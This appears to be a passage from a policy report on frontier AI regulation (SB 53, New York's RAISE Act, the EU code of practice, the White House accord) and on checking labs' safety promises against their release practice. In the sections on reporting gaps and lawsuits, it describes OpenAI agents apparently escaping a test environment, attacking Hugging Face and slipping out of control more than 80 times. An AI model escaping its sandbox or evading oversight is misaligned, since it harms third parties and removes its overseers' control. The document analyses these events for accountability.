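When a large developer releases a new model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments, their results and how outsiders were involved. It can do this in a system card published on launch day, so nobody outside the company has to read the summary before customers get the model. The developer must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of its assessments of internal use, normally every three months. These summaries are confidential, and the Act gives the office no power to reject them. In its findings, the legislature said it aimed to increase transparency and acknowledged that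 safety would also depend on developers taking due care.

The state has few ways to discover that a company is breaking its framework. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, complained in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that enforcement would depend on media reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The Act does protect some whistleblowers, since a developer may not punish staff who manage these risks for telling the attorney general about a violation or a serious danger.

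The rules on reporting incidents have a large gap, as the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 showed. KQED reports that Hugging Face shut down the intrusion days before OpenAI connected the attack to its own testing. Under SB 53, a developer must report a loss of control over a model, or a theft of its weights, only if it causes death or bodily injury. The developer must also report harm on a catastrophic scale, and any case where a model deceives it in a way that clearly raises the risk of catastrophe. An agent can therefore break into another company's servers without triggering any duty to report.

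### New York

The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in 2025 would have prohibited a large developer from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), Governor Kathy Hochul objected that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity" and signed it only after the legislature agreed to amend it. The amended Act drops the prohibition. It now requires the same frameworks and transparency reports as California's law and uses the same definition of catastrophic risk, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

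The main difference is that New York will have a regulator. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, an April 2026 alert from the law firm Wiley, explains that a new office in the Department of Financial Services can write rules under the Act. California's Office of Emergency Services mostly receives reports. The New York office could give developers more detailed duties without a new law, though nobody yet knows how it will use this power.

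It will share enforcement with the state's attorney general, according to Davis Polk's *New York joins California*. The attorney general can sue over missing reports and false statements, but private citizens can't, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models*. New York's penalties for repeat violations are three times California's maximum, and its deadline for reporting incidents is much shorter.

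### The European Union

The EU's AI Act requires developers to reduce risk as well as document it. Under Article 55, the provider of a general-purpose model with systemic risk must test the model, assess and mitigate the risk, report serious incidents, and protect the model against theft and attack. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. These duties have applied to new models since August 2025, and providers of older models have until August 2027 to comply.

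Article 55 is short, and as GovAI notes, the safety and security chapter of the EU's code of practice supplies the detail. Companies that sign the code can use it to show that they comply. A company that doesn't sign must show the European Commission that it has another adequate way of complying. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed in 2025. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

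Signatories must examine at least four risks: cyberattacks, loss of control, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They set criteria for an acceptable level of each risk, with a safety margin, and go ahead with a model only if it meets those criteria. They then send the AI Office, the Commission's regulator for these models, a report that justifies this judgement and states the conditions under which the justification would no longer hold. Signatories must also use independent evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they can't find anyone qualified.

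This comes close to requiring a safety case. Heron's developer could reuse most of its existing safety case, including the list of events that would lead it to reopen the case. But the developer chooses the criteria, and it can send the full report up to 15 business days after release if it provides an interim version and acts in good faith. The AI Office may therefore not see the complete argument until the model has been on sale for weeks.

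The Commission can still demand information afterwards, evaluate the model itself and, if necessary, order the provider to restrict or withdraw it. For a company with €30 billion in annual turnover, the maximum fine is €900 million. The code also covers more incidents than SB 53. Signatories have five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving their model, whether or not anyone was hurt.

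### What happens to a promise when the law enforces it

SB 53 lets California fine a large developer for breaking its own framework. Before 2026, a developer could publish a strict promise, get good publicity and later break the promise without a fine. Now it can reduce its legal risk either by keeping the promise or by making a vaguer one.

Suppose Heron's developer is considering a rule that it will stop training within 48 hours if Heron passes a certain test. A two-week halt would cost it $70 million. If it ignored the rule, and the attorney general had a 20% chance of finding out and winning the maximum penalty for one violation, the expected fine would be $200,000, which is far too small to make the company stop training. The company's lawyers could avoid even that risk by replacing the rule with a promise to "take appropriate measures". A small penalty may therefore discourage companies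 from making precise promises while doing little to make them keep the expensive ones.

A public lawsuit could also damage a company's reputation, which could hurt it more than the fine. The Act doesn't define what counts as a single violation, so a long breach might count as several and cost several million dollars. Higher fines alone would still give companies a reason to write vague frameworks. They would work better with a minimum standard for what a framework must promise, which the EU's code partly provides and SB 53 does not.

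A Californian developer can also loosen its framework to avoid violating it. SB 53 requires the company to publish a material change and the reasons for it within 30 days, but doesn't require advance notice or anyone's consent.

### Separate documents for the law

Anthropic and OpenAI now each have a voluntary policy and a separate compliance framework. Anthropic describes its Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary and addresses laws such as SB 53 in its Frontier Compliance Framework.

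The voluntary policy and the compliance framework differ in scope. In the voluntary policy, "catastrophic risk" refers to harms such as threats to human existence or the destabilisation of global systems, a much higher threshold than SB 53's 50 deaths. GovAI found that version 3.0 of the policy removed radiological and nuclear risks and references to cyber operations. SB 53's definition includes all of these, so the compliance framework has to cover risks that the better-known voluntary policy leaves out.

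In a list of criticisms that thezvi reproduces, Nathan Calvin called Anthropic's compliance framework a weaker alternative with no binding provisions on internal deployment. Amodei defended the framework as necessary for flexibility. SB 53 requires a company to describe how it manages the risk from internal use, but that description can be accurate without setting any limits.

SB 53 requires a developer's framework to address risks from the internal use of its models, such as a model evading oversight. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework covers evasion of oversight but no other risk from internal use, so OpenAI seems to read the requirement narrowly.

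The split between the voluntary policy and the compliance document matters most when a company breaks the voluntary policy. OpenAI's promise to halt development at the Critical level, which caused the dispute over Astra, is in its Preparedness Framework. If only the compliance document counts under SB 53, and it omits the promise, California can't fine OpenAI for breaking it. The attorney general could argue that both documents count, because the Act defines a framework broadly, as documented protocols for managing catastrophic risk. The Act also forbids materially misleading statements about how a company manages such risk, wherever the company makes them, but a company has a defence if the statement was reasonable and made in good faith.

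### Complaints and lawsuits

The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged in February 2026 that OpenAI had broken SB 53 when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI wrote in the model's system card, *GPT-5.3-Codex*, that it was treating the model as High in cybersecurity as a precaution because it could not rule out that level. The Midas Project argued that a High rating also required safeguards against misalignment, and that OpenAI did not appear to have put them in place.

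According to Fortune's *OpenAI violated California's AI safety law* (2026), OpenAI replied that the Midas Project had misread the framework, but conceded that the wording was "ambiguous". OpenAI said the extra safeguards were necessary only for a model that could also work on its own for long periods, and it believed GPT-5.3-Codex could not. The Midas Project could not test its own interpretation in court, because only the attorney general can sue for penalties under the Act.

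The Hugging Face attack led to stronger action. On 4 August, a coalition of states demanded answers from OpenAI. The coalition had 15 members, according to Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. Its letter, published as Iowa Attorney General's *MultiState Letter to OpenAI re Hugging Face* (2026), criticised the company for failing to confirm that its isolated test environment was in fact isolated.

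California sued on 16 November. It was the first state to sue over the cyberattacks, according to Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour*. The complaint relies on two bodies of law much older than SB 53. One prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and the other allows the state to stop a public nuisance. In the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the state alleges that OpenAI:

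- tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight
- missed or ignored signs, in the weeks before the attack, that its agents had escaped
- misled the public about its safeguards and broke its own internal policies
- gave investigators little more than public information and redacted messages, after admitting that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing.

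OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri responded that the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. According to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), he said the company had published detailed technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards, and that it would keep working with the attorney general's office. International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* stressed that no court had ruled on the allegations.

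California is seeking up to $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. With two named defendants, the maximum would be $400,000 if the court counted 80 incidents as violations, or $500 million if it counted 100,000 misled customers. The state also wants a court order that OpenAI develop and test its models safely. Such an order would go further than SB 53, which requires OpenAI to publish and follow its own rules but does not require it to be safe. The order would bind only OpenAI, and only if California wins.

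The case could also make voluntary promises riskier. California argues that OpenAI's assurances about monitoring and secure testing were deceptive. If the court agrees, a company could face penalties for breaking a promise that the law didn't require.

### The White House accord and Congress

Federal policy on releasing frontier models still relies on a voluntary framework, which the June executive order set up, as Morgan Lewis' *Executive Order Promotes Public-Private Cooperation on AI Innovation and Security* (2026) explains. The leading companies met officials at the White House in early August to discuss the framework, as Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*. A group of organisations has since argued, in Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), that Congress needs to see the framework while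 it decides how to regulate AI.

The agreement on independent evaluations that Anthropic, OpenAI and four other companies signed on 29 September is called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Microsoft's chief executive attended the meeting but did not sign. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* describes the four layers of control in the one-page text:

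- Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended.
- An internal team checks that the controls work.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the safeguards operate as intended.
- An independent committee of the board oversees all of this.

Trump called the accord "morally binding" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*), but nobody can enforce it in court. It also doesn't require a company to show that a model is safe enough. An auditor could truthfully confirm that every safeguard works as intended even if the safeguards are too weak for the model. The signatories left open the possibility of turning the measures into law. Amodei called the accord "a start", while David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, presented it as the companies accepting responsibility for safety.

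Members of Congress have proposed binding rules, including a bill that Reuters describes as requiring independent security audits of the most powerful models. These audits would give outsiders more evidence than SB 53 does, though a secure model can still be dangerous when its owner uses it. None of these proposals was law by December 2026, and some could reduce developers' obligations to the public. The White House's legislative plan would override state AI laws without creating a new regulator, according to a machine-written summary in AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026).

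Anthropic has also drafted a federal bill, which leaked. thezvi describes it as a variation on another bill, the Frontier Act, stronger in some ways and weaker in others. It would let the federal government block a model, but Calvin thinks the standard for doing so is enormously high. The draft would also override significant parts of state law, so thezvi doubts it would be better than no bill. SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it, so a weak federal law could leave Californian developers with fewer duties than they have now.

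## Checking release practice against the promises

Regulators enforce very few of the promises companies make about releases, so journalists, watchdog groups and former staff do most of the checking. They can easily mistake disappointing conduct for a broken promise, or fail to notice a broken promise for months.

### A method

A fair check takes five steps:

1. Quote the promise as it stood on the day of the release.
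2. Find dated evidence of what the company did, if possible in its own documents.
3. Check whether the company had changed the rule before it applied.
4. Check whether the promise was precise enough for anyone to break it.
5. Record the company's explanation, and only then give a verdict.

The first step matters because companies keep rewriting their frameworks. Google DeepMind lists four versions of its framework, dated May 2024, February 2025, September 2025 and April 2026. The *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) came out in February, so a checker should judge that model by the September 2025 version, not the April 2026 one.

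The third step distinguishes broken promises from withdrawn ones. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, but the promise had not yet required a pause, so dropping it was not a breach. People who had relied on the promise can still complain about the change.

Here is the method applied to nine cases:

| Case | Promise in force | What happened | Company's explanation | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
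| OpenAI's computing power, 2023 | 20% of the supply secured by July 2023, over four years, for alignment research | OpenAI dissolved the team within a year | No published accounts | Probable breach |
| xAI's framework | Publish by February 2025 | A draft on time, the final version in August | None known | Breach, later repaired |
| Mistral's framework | Publish by February 2025 | Nothing by June 2026 | None known | Breach |
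| Gemini 2.5 Pro, March 2025 | Publish a report on each significant new model | The report came about three weeks after launch | The launch version was experimental | Late, but the promise had no deadline |
| GPT-4.1, April 2025 | The same | No system card | Not a frontier model | Too vague to test |
| Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | Stronger safeguards against weapons misuse | On for customers, off on contractor platforms | A mistaken setting | Kept in part |
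| Grok Code Fast 1, August 2025 | xAI's new framework | The release violated its terms | None known | Breach |
| Gemini 3 Pro, November 2025 | Publish a report on each significant new model | Two reports in the month of release | None needed | Kept |
| GPT-5.3-Codex, February 2026 | Safeguards to match a High rating | Released without some that critics considered mandatory | The wording was ambiguous | Disputed |

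This table doesn't show how often companies break their promises, because watchdogs publicise breaches, while reports that come out on time rarely make the news. Estimating that rate would require listing all of a company's promises in advance and checking each one at every release.

### The computing-power pledge

In July 2023, OpenAI announced a "superalignment" team to work out how people could control AI much smarter than themselves. It promised to dedicate 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to this work over four years. The team's two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Fortune reported the same month, citing people familiar with the team, that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for computing power and that the team had never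 received close to 20%.

Outsiders could not check whether OpenAI kept the pledge, because only OpenAI knew how much computing power it had secured. The wording also left open whether the company had to provide the 20% evenly over the four years, which run until July 2027, or could leave most of it until the end. OpenAI could also argue that other teams' alignment research counts toward the 20%.

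The pledge becomes easier to meet as a company's computing power grows. If that power triples every year, a fifth of the company's 2023 supply is less than 1% of its supply three years later. OpenAI may therefore have used the promised amount on alignment by now without giving the work anything like the priority people thought it had promised. It could settle the question by publishing the figures.

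### Missing and late reports

Google, OpenAI and five other companies promised the White House in July 2023 that they would publish reports on significant new models. Google launched Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025, calling it its most capable model yet. It had published no safety report by 9 April, when Fortune (2025) reported that critics said Google had broken both this promise and the commitments it made at Seoul. Google said the launch was experimental. That is a weak excuse, because the public could already use the model, and an experimental model can do as much harm as a finished one. But the White House promise set no deadline, so Google could say it had kept the promise when the report appeared in mid-April.

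OpenAI released GPT-4.1 that same month without a system card, saying it was not a frontier model. The White House promise covered only models more powerful than the current frontier. GPT-4.1 was covered if "current" meant July 2023, but probably exempt if it meant the day of each release, because OpenAI already had stronger models. The text doesn't make clear which meaning the signatories intended.

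xAI has the weakest record on reports. At Seoul it had promised a framework by February 2025, and that month it published a draft that covered only future models not yet in development. xAI (2025) dated the final version 20 August. In between, it released Grok 4 without a system card. Fortune (2025) reported that the company claimed to have tested the model internally but gave no details. xAI's first model card came out with the final framework, according to *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a critique on the forum LessWrong.

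*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) cites the missing report on Grok 4 as an example of a company failing to follow its framework. But xAI's framework was still a draft when the model was released, so the company may not have broken any rule then in force. The paper also notes that the draft contained specific capability thresholds, that Grok 4 exceeded the ones for cyberattacks, and that the final version, adopted just after the release, left the thresholds out.

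Within weeks of publishing the final framework, xAI released a coding model, Grok Code Fast 1, that violated it. This case is clearer than the previous one because there is no ambiguity about dates or drafts. Drew reported in *XAI Broke Its Safety Policy With Coding Model* that the evidence came from xAI's own documents and that a watchdog, AI Lab Watch, had spotted it. According to the critique on LessWrong, however, the framework would have reduced risk very little even if xAI had followed it.

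Google and xAI have since published safety reports more regularly. Google published the *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) and a separate *Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) in the month it released the model. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), from April, covers malicious use and loss of control, and includes tests of the model's abilities in weapons, cyberattacks and manipulation. By then European and Californian rules had made such reports compulsory for the largest developers, so the improvement is only weak evidence that voluntary promises work.

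Reports published on time can also leave a lot out. The Future of Life Institute found that xAI had published no data on whether its models could automate AI research. It also found no procedure connecting a breached threshold to a decision about release, which made the thresholds "effectively non-binding". xAI published a new framework (2026) on 30 June, after the institute had stopped collecting evidence.

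Testing time is harder to check, because companies have rarely promised a specific amount. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had given some testers less than a week with a new model, compared with months for GPT-4. OpenAI replied that it had made its tests more efficient, partly through automation. Automated tests may well be faster, but an outside team still needs time to learn how a model behaves. Apollo Research had three days with Astra in 2026. Neither case broke a promise, because OpenAI had set no minimum. A company could easily make its testing promise checkable by setting one.

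### Promises that were kept

Most large developers met the Seoul deadline or came close to it. The signatories Mistral and Z.ai still had no framework when the Future of Life Institute finished collecting evidence in June 2026, sixteen months after the deadline.

OpenAI's cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra also counts in its favour. The company had promised to hold back models that did not meet its standards, and it did so even though it had planned to launch this one.

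Anthropic cites the stronger safeguards it activated in May 2025 as evidence that its policy worked. Anyone checking that summer would have agreed, because the safeguards were running on the public product and Anthropic had documented them. But the biological filters had been off on the contractor platforms since that May, which became public only in August 2026. Anthropic itself did not know about the gap in 2025. A judgment that a promise was kept therefore often means only that no contrary evidence has come out yet, especially when the promise concerns something inside the company.

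### What staff report

Staff can see things that do not appear in any published report. The most relevant witness so far is David Robinson, who resigned from OpenAI after three and a half years and explained why in The Atlantic on 3 October 2026. He led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports for 12 frontier launches and the drafting of its current Preparedness Framework. He was also the lead writer of the Astra system card, according to thezvi, who quotes his account at length.

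Robinson mainly criticizes what OpenAI calls iterative deployment, in which it releases a system, finds the problems and then strengthens the safeguards. According to Voice of Sikkim's *David Robinson OpenAI Resignation*, he argued that this makes periodic failures inevitable and that the failures grow as models become more capable. He wants AI companies to work more like nuclear plants or busy airports, with several layers of protection and slow, careful planning. As far as he knew, none of his colleagues at OpenAI had ever had experience making aircraft fly safely or keeping reactors from melting down. That supports the complaint by Feakins and colleagues that AI developers have adopted the safety case without the practice behind it.

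OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, responded that the company tries to keep its models from becoming more capable than it can safely manage, and pauses training or holds models back when necessary. Joshua Achiam, who works at OpenAI, called the core of Robinson's critique "substantial and correct" and thought that practices that had worked a year earlier could no longer prevent serious incidents. Another OpenAI employee, who posts as roon, defended iterative deployment as a great success because it may be how the industry learns that further scaling is too dangerous.

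Achiam's agreement is stronger evidence than either defence because it goes against his employer's interest. Robinson acknowledged using a public relations firm, but this shows only that he wanted an audience.

His testimony is mainly about culture, and he wrote that people need to look deeper than specific rules. The case table would therefore not cover most of what worries him. The News' *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* summarises his complaint as rushing from one launch to the next with too little time for care. A company could do that and still publish every system card on launch day.

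OpenAI dismissed three other researchers, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, at about the same time. Korbak worked on safety, and Wang and Balesni worked on alignment. OpenAI said they had handled sensitive information outside its procedures and broken the trust their work depended on, according to The Standard's *OpenAI says three staffers fired for mishandling 'sensitive' info*. They had allegedly passed some of the information to an outside AI safety organisation. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak Of Confidential Data* reports that neither the information nor the organisation is publicly known.

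The three then published an open letter to OpenAI's board and safety committees. They urged the company to preserve its ability to monitor advanced models and to protect open discussion of safety, and warned that the dismissals could discourage other staff from speaking up. In a 9 October statement, reported in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, OpenAI denied that the dismissals had anything to do with raising concerns. It said it had found a breach beyond what the letter described, but agreed with the researchers that preserving monitorability requires an industry-wide commitment.

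Outsiders cannot tell from this whether the dismissals were fair. Three weeks before the news broke, Korbak wrote publicly that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did and very happy to be allowed to say so. This suggests that staff could criticise the company openly at the time, but it is also consistent with the company later losing patience. Korbak had been OpenAI's technical contact for METR and Redwood Research during their study of the Hugging Face attack, though nobody has reported a link between that work and the dismissals.

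An independent investigator could find out more by checking how OpenAI treated other employees who shared similar material for commercial reasons. The researchers' account would look stronger if OpenAI had only warned those employees, and OpenAI's would look stronger if it had dismissed them too. Whichever account is right, staff may now be more careful about talking to outside evaluators, which would make external review less informative.

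Warnings given before an incident are better evidence than criticism made afterwards. The New York Times reported on 29 September that OpenAI employees had raised concerns with executives about security and model monitoring before some agents escaped, according to Mint's *OpenAI fires 3 AI safety researchers for allegedly sharing confidential company information*. Dated copies of those warnings and the replies would show whether the company had ignored a known problem.

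A lack of public criticism from staff is weak evidence that a company is keeping its safety promises. The Future of Life Institute considers Meta's whistleblowing policy reasonable as written, but the company undermines it by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement. OpenAI gets more criticism from its former staff than Meta or xAI does, perhaps partly because its staff are more willing or able to speak.

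### Two sets of ratings

The Future of Life Institute grades companies from A to F. For the summer 2026 edition of its AI Safety Index, seven experts considered 37 indicators in six areas, from risk assessment to governance. SaferAI, another nonprofit, examines only the text of safety frameworks. In its study, Stelling and colleagues scored twelve frameworks from 0 to 100% against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The table gives results for the nine companies in the index.

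| Company | Index, overall | Index, safety framework | SaferAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B- | 34% |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | 33% |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | 20% |
| Meta | D+ | C- | 21% |
| Z.ai | D- | D- | No framework |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | No framework |
| xAI | F | D | 16% |
| DeepSeek | F | F | No framework |
| Mistral | F | F | No framework |

The SaferAI scores are partly out of date. They cover Anthropic's policy before it dropped the promise to pause, and SaferAI updated its ratings in July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute. The median score in the study was 18%. SaferAI discloses that it helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third with 24%.

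Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that a framework can score well even if the company doesn't follow it. For example, xAI scored 75% for its commitment to publish risk assessments, the same as OpenAI and Anthropic, although it had released Grok 4 without one. The criteria also give credit for having a process regardless of its quality, so a company can get credit for setting a threshold that is far too high.

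The institute's index covers practice as well as promises, but it is based mostly on what companies publish, which the institute cannot verify. It leaves out the security of model weights because there is too little public information. Within each area, the experts decide how much each indicator counts.

Some indicators reward cooperation rather than safety. One gives credit for answering the institute's survey, and the four companies that did not answer ranked in the bottom four places. Careless companies may be more likely to ignore surveys, but not answering also leaves the experts with less evidence of good practice. NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns* records Mistral's objection that the index does not suit its approach of publishing models for others to download and modify. The objection is partly valid for measures such as account monitoring, but it does not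 explain why Mistral missed the Seoul deadline it had accepted.

The overall grades average out large differences between areas. Anthropic's C+ includes a B+ for sharing information and a D+ for existential safety, which covers plans for AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. No company scored above a D+ in existential safety. That grade is more useful than the overall one for judging whether a company could control a much more capable model.

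Changes in grades between editions are also hard to interpret. OpenAI fell from C+ to C, but the institute had added two indicators, on safety incidents and military use, and one new expert. The fall might reflect worse conduct, the new indicators or a stricter panel. The evidence also stops at 3 June 2026, before the Hugging Face attack and the release of Astra. The experts could not have known about the gap in Anthropic's filters either, because it was not yet public.

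The indices are useful for comparing companies and finding missing safeguards, but they can't show whether a particular release complied with a particular promise. That requires checking each case.

### Explaining the gaps

Companies most often blame competition. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) describes a voluntary system that has begun to erode before governments have put a lasting alternative in place. Competition is a good explanation for the weakened promises to pause, because a company that pauses alone could lose its position, but it doesn't explain a missing report well. If xAI had already tested Grok 4, as it claimed, it could have published the results in very little time.

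Unclear rules explain the disputes over GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.3-Codex reasonably well, but not why Mistral published no framework. The companies also wrote most of these rules themselves. Stelling and colleagues found that most frameworks use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for important actions, including pausing development. A company can fairly blame unclear wording once, but if it doesn't clarify it after a dispute, it begins to look as if the company prefers the wording unclear.

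Robinson's testimony supports weak culture as an explanation at OpenAI, and Achiam's response makes it more credible. But culture doesn't explain everything. thezvi considers Anthropic's safety culture relatively strong, though still inadequate, yet it ran contractor platforms without filters for most of a year. That failure looks more like poor engineering control than indifference.

Companies can also change their minds honestly. Amodei defends Anthropic's policy changes as necessary for flexibility and, in a reply that thezvi reproduces, lists choices that cost the company money, including biological filters so strict that competitors advertise their own as more permissive, and a refusal to sell to companies under Chinese control. These choices make it less likely that Anthropic changed its policy simply to earn more, but they do not rule out self-deception, since people who sincerely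 want to stay at the frontier will find arguments for staying there persuasive.

The four explanations predict different internal records. Suppose that Heron's system card came out a month late:

- If competition was the cause, the records should show that managers moved the launch forward after a rival's announcement and left the date of the card unchanged.
- If the rule was unclear, staff should have asked before the launch whether it applied, and received an answer with reasons. An interpretation that first appears after a journalist calls is much less convincing.
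- If the culture was weak, there should be warnings that nobody answered, and similar lapses where meeting the promise would have cost almost nothing.
- If the company had honestly changed its view, it should have written down the new view before the launch, along with reasons that it also applied when they were inconvenient.

More than one of these explanations could be true, because a company under pressure from rivals may prefer to leave its rules vague. On the public evidence, competition explains most of the retreat from promises to pause, while the missing frameworks and reports seem more likely to have been a low priority. The second conclusion is tentative, because neither xAI nor Mistral has publicly explained its reasons in a way outsiders could check.

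Few outsiders can see such records. METR's embedded team at Anthropic could look at some of them, and California may obtain OpenAI's records through its lawsuit. For xAI, Meta and Mistral, outsiders still depend on leaks and what the companies choose to publish.
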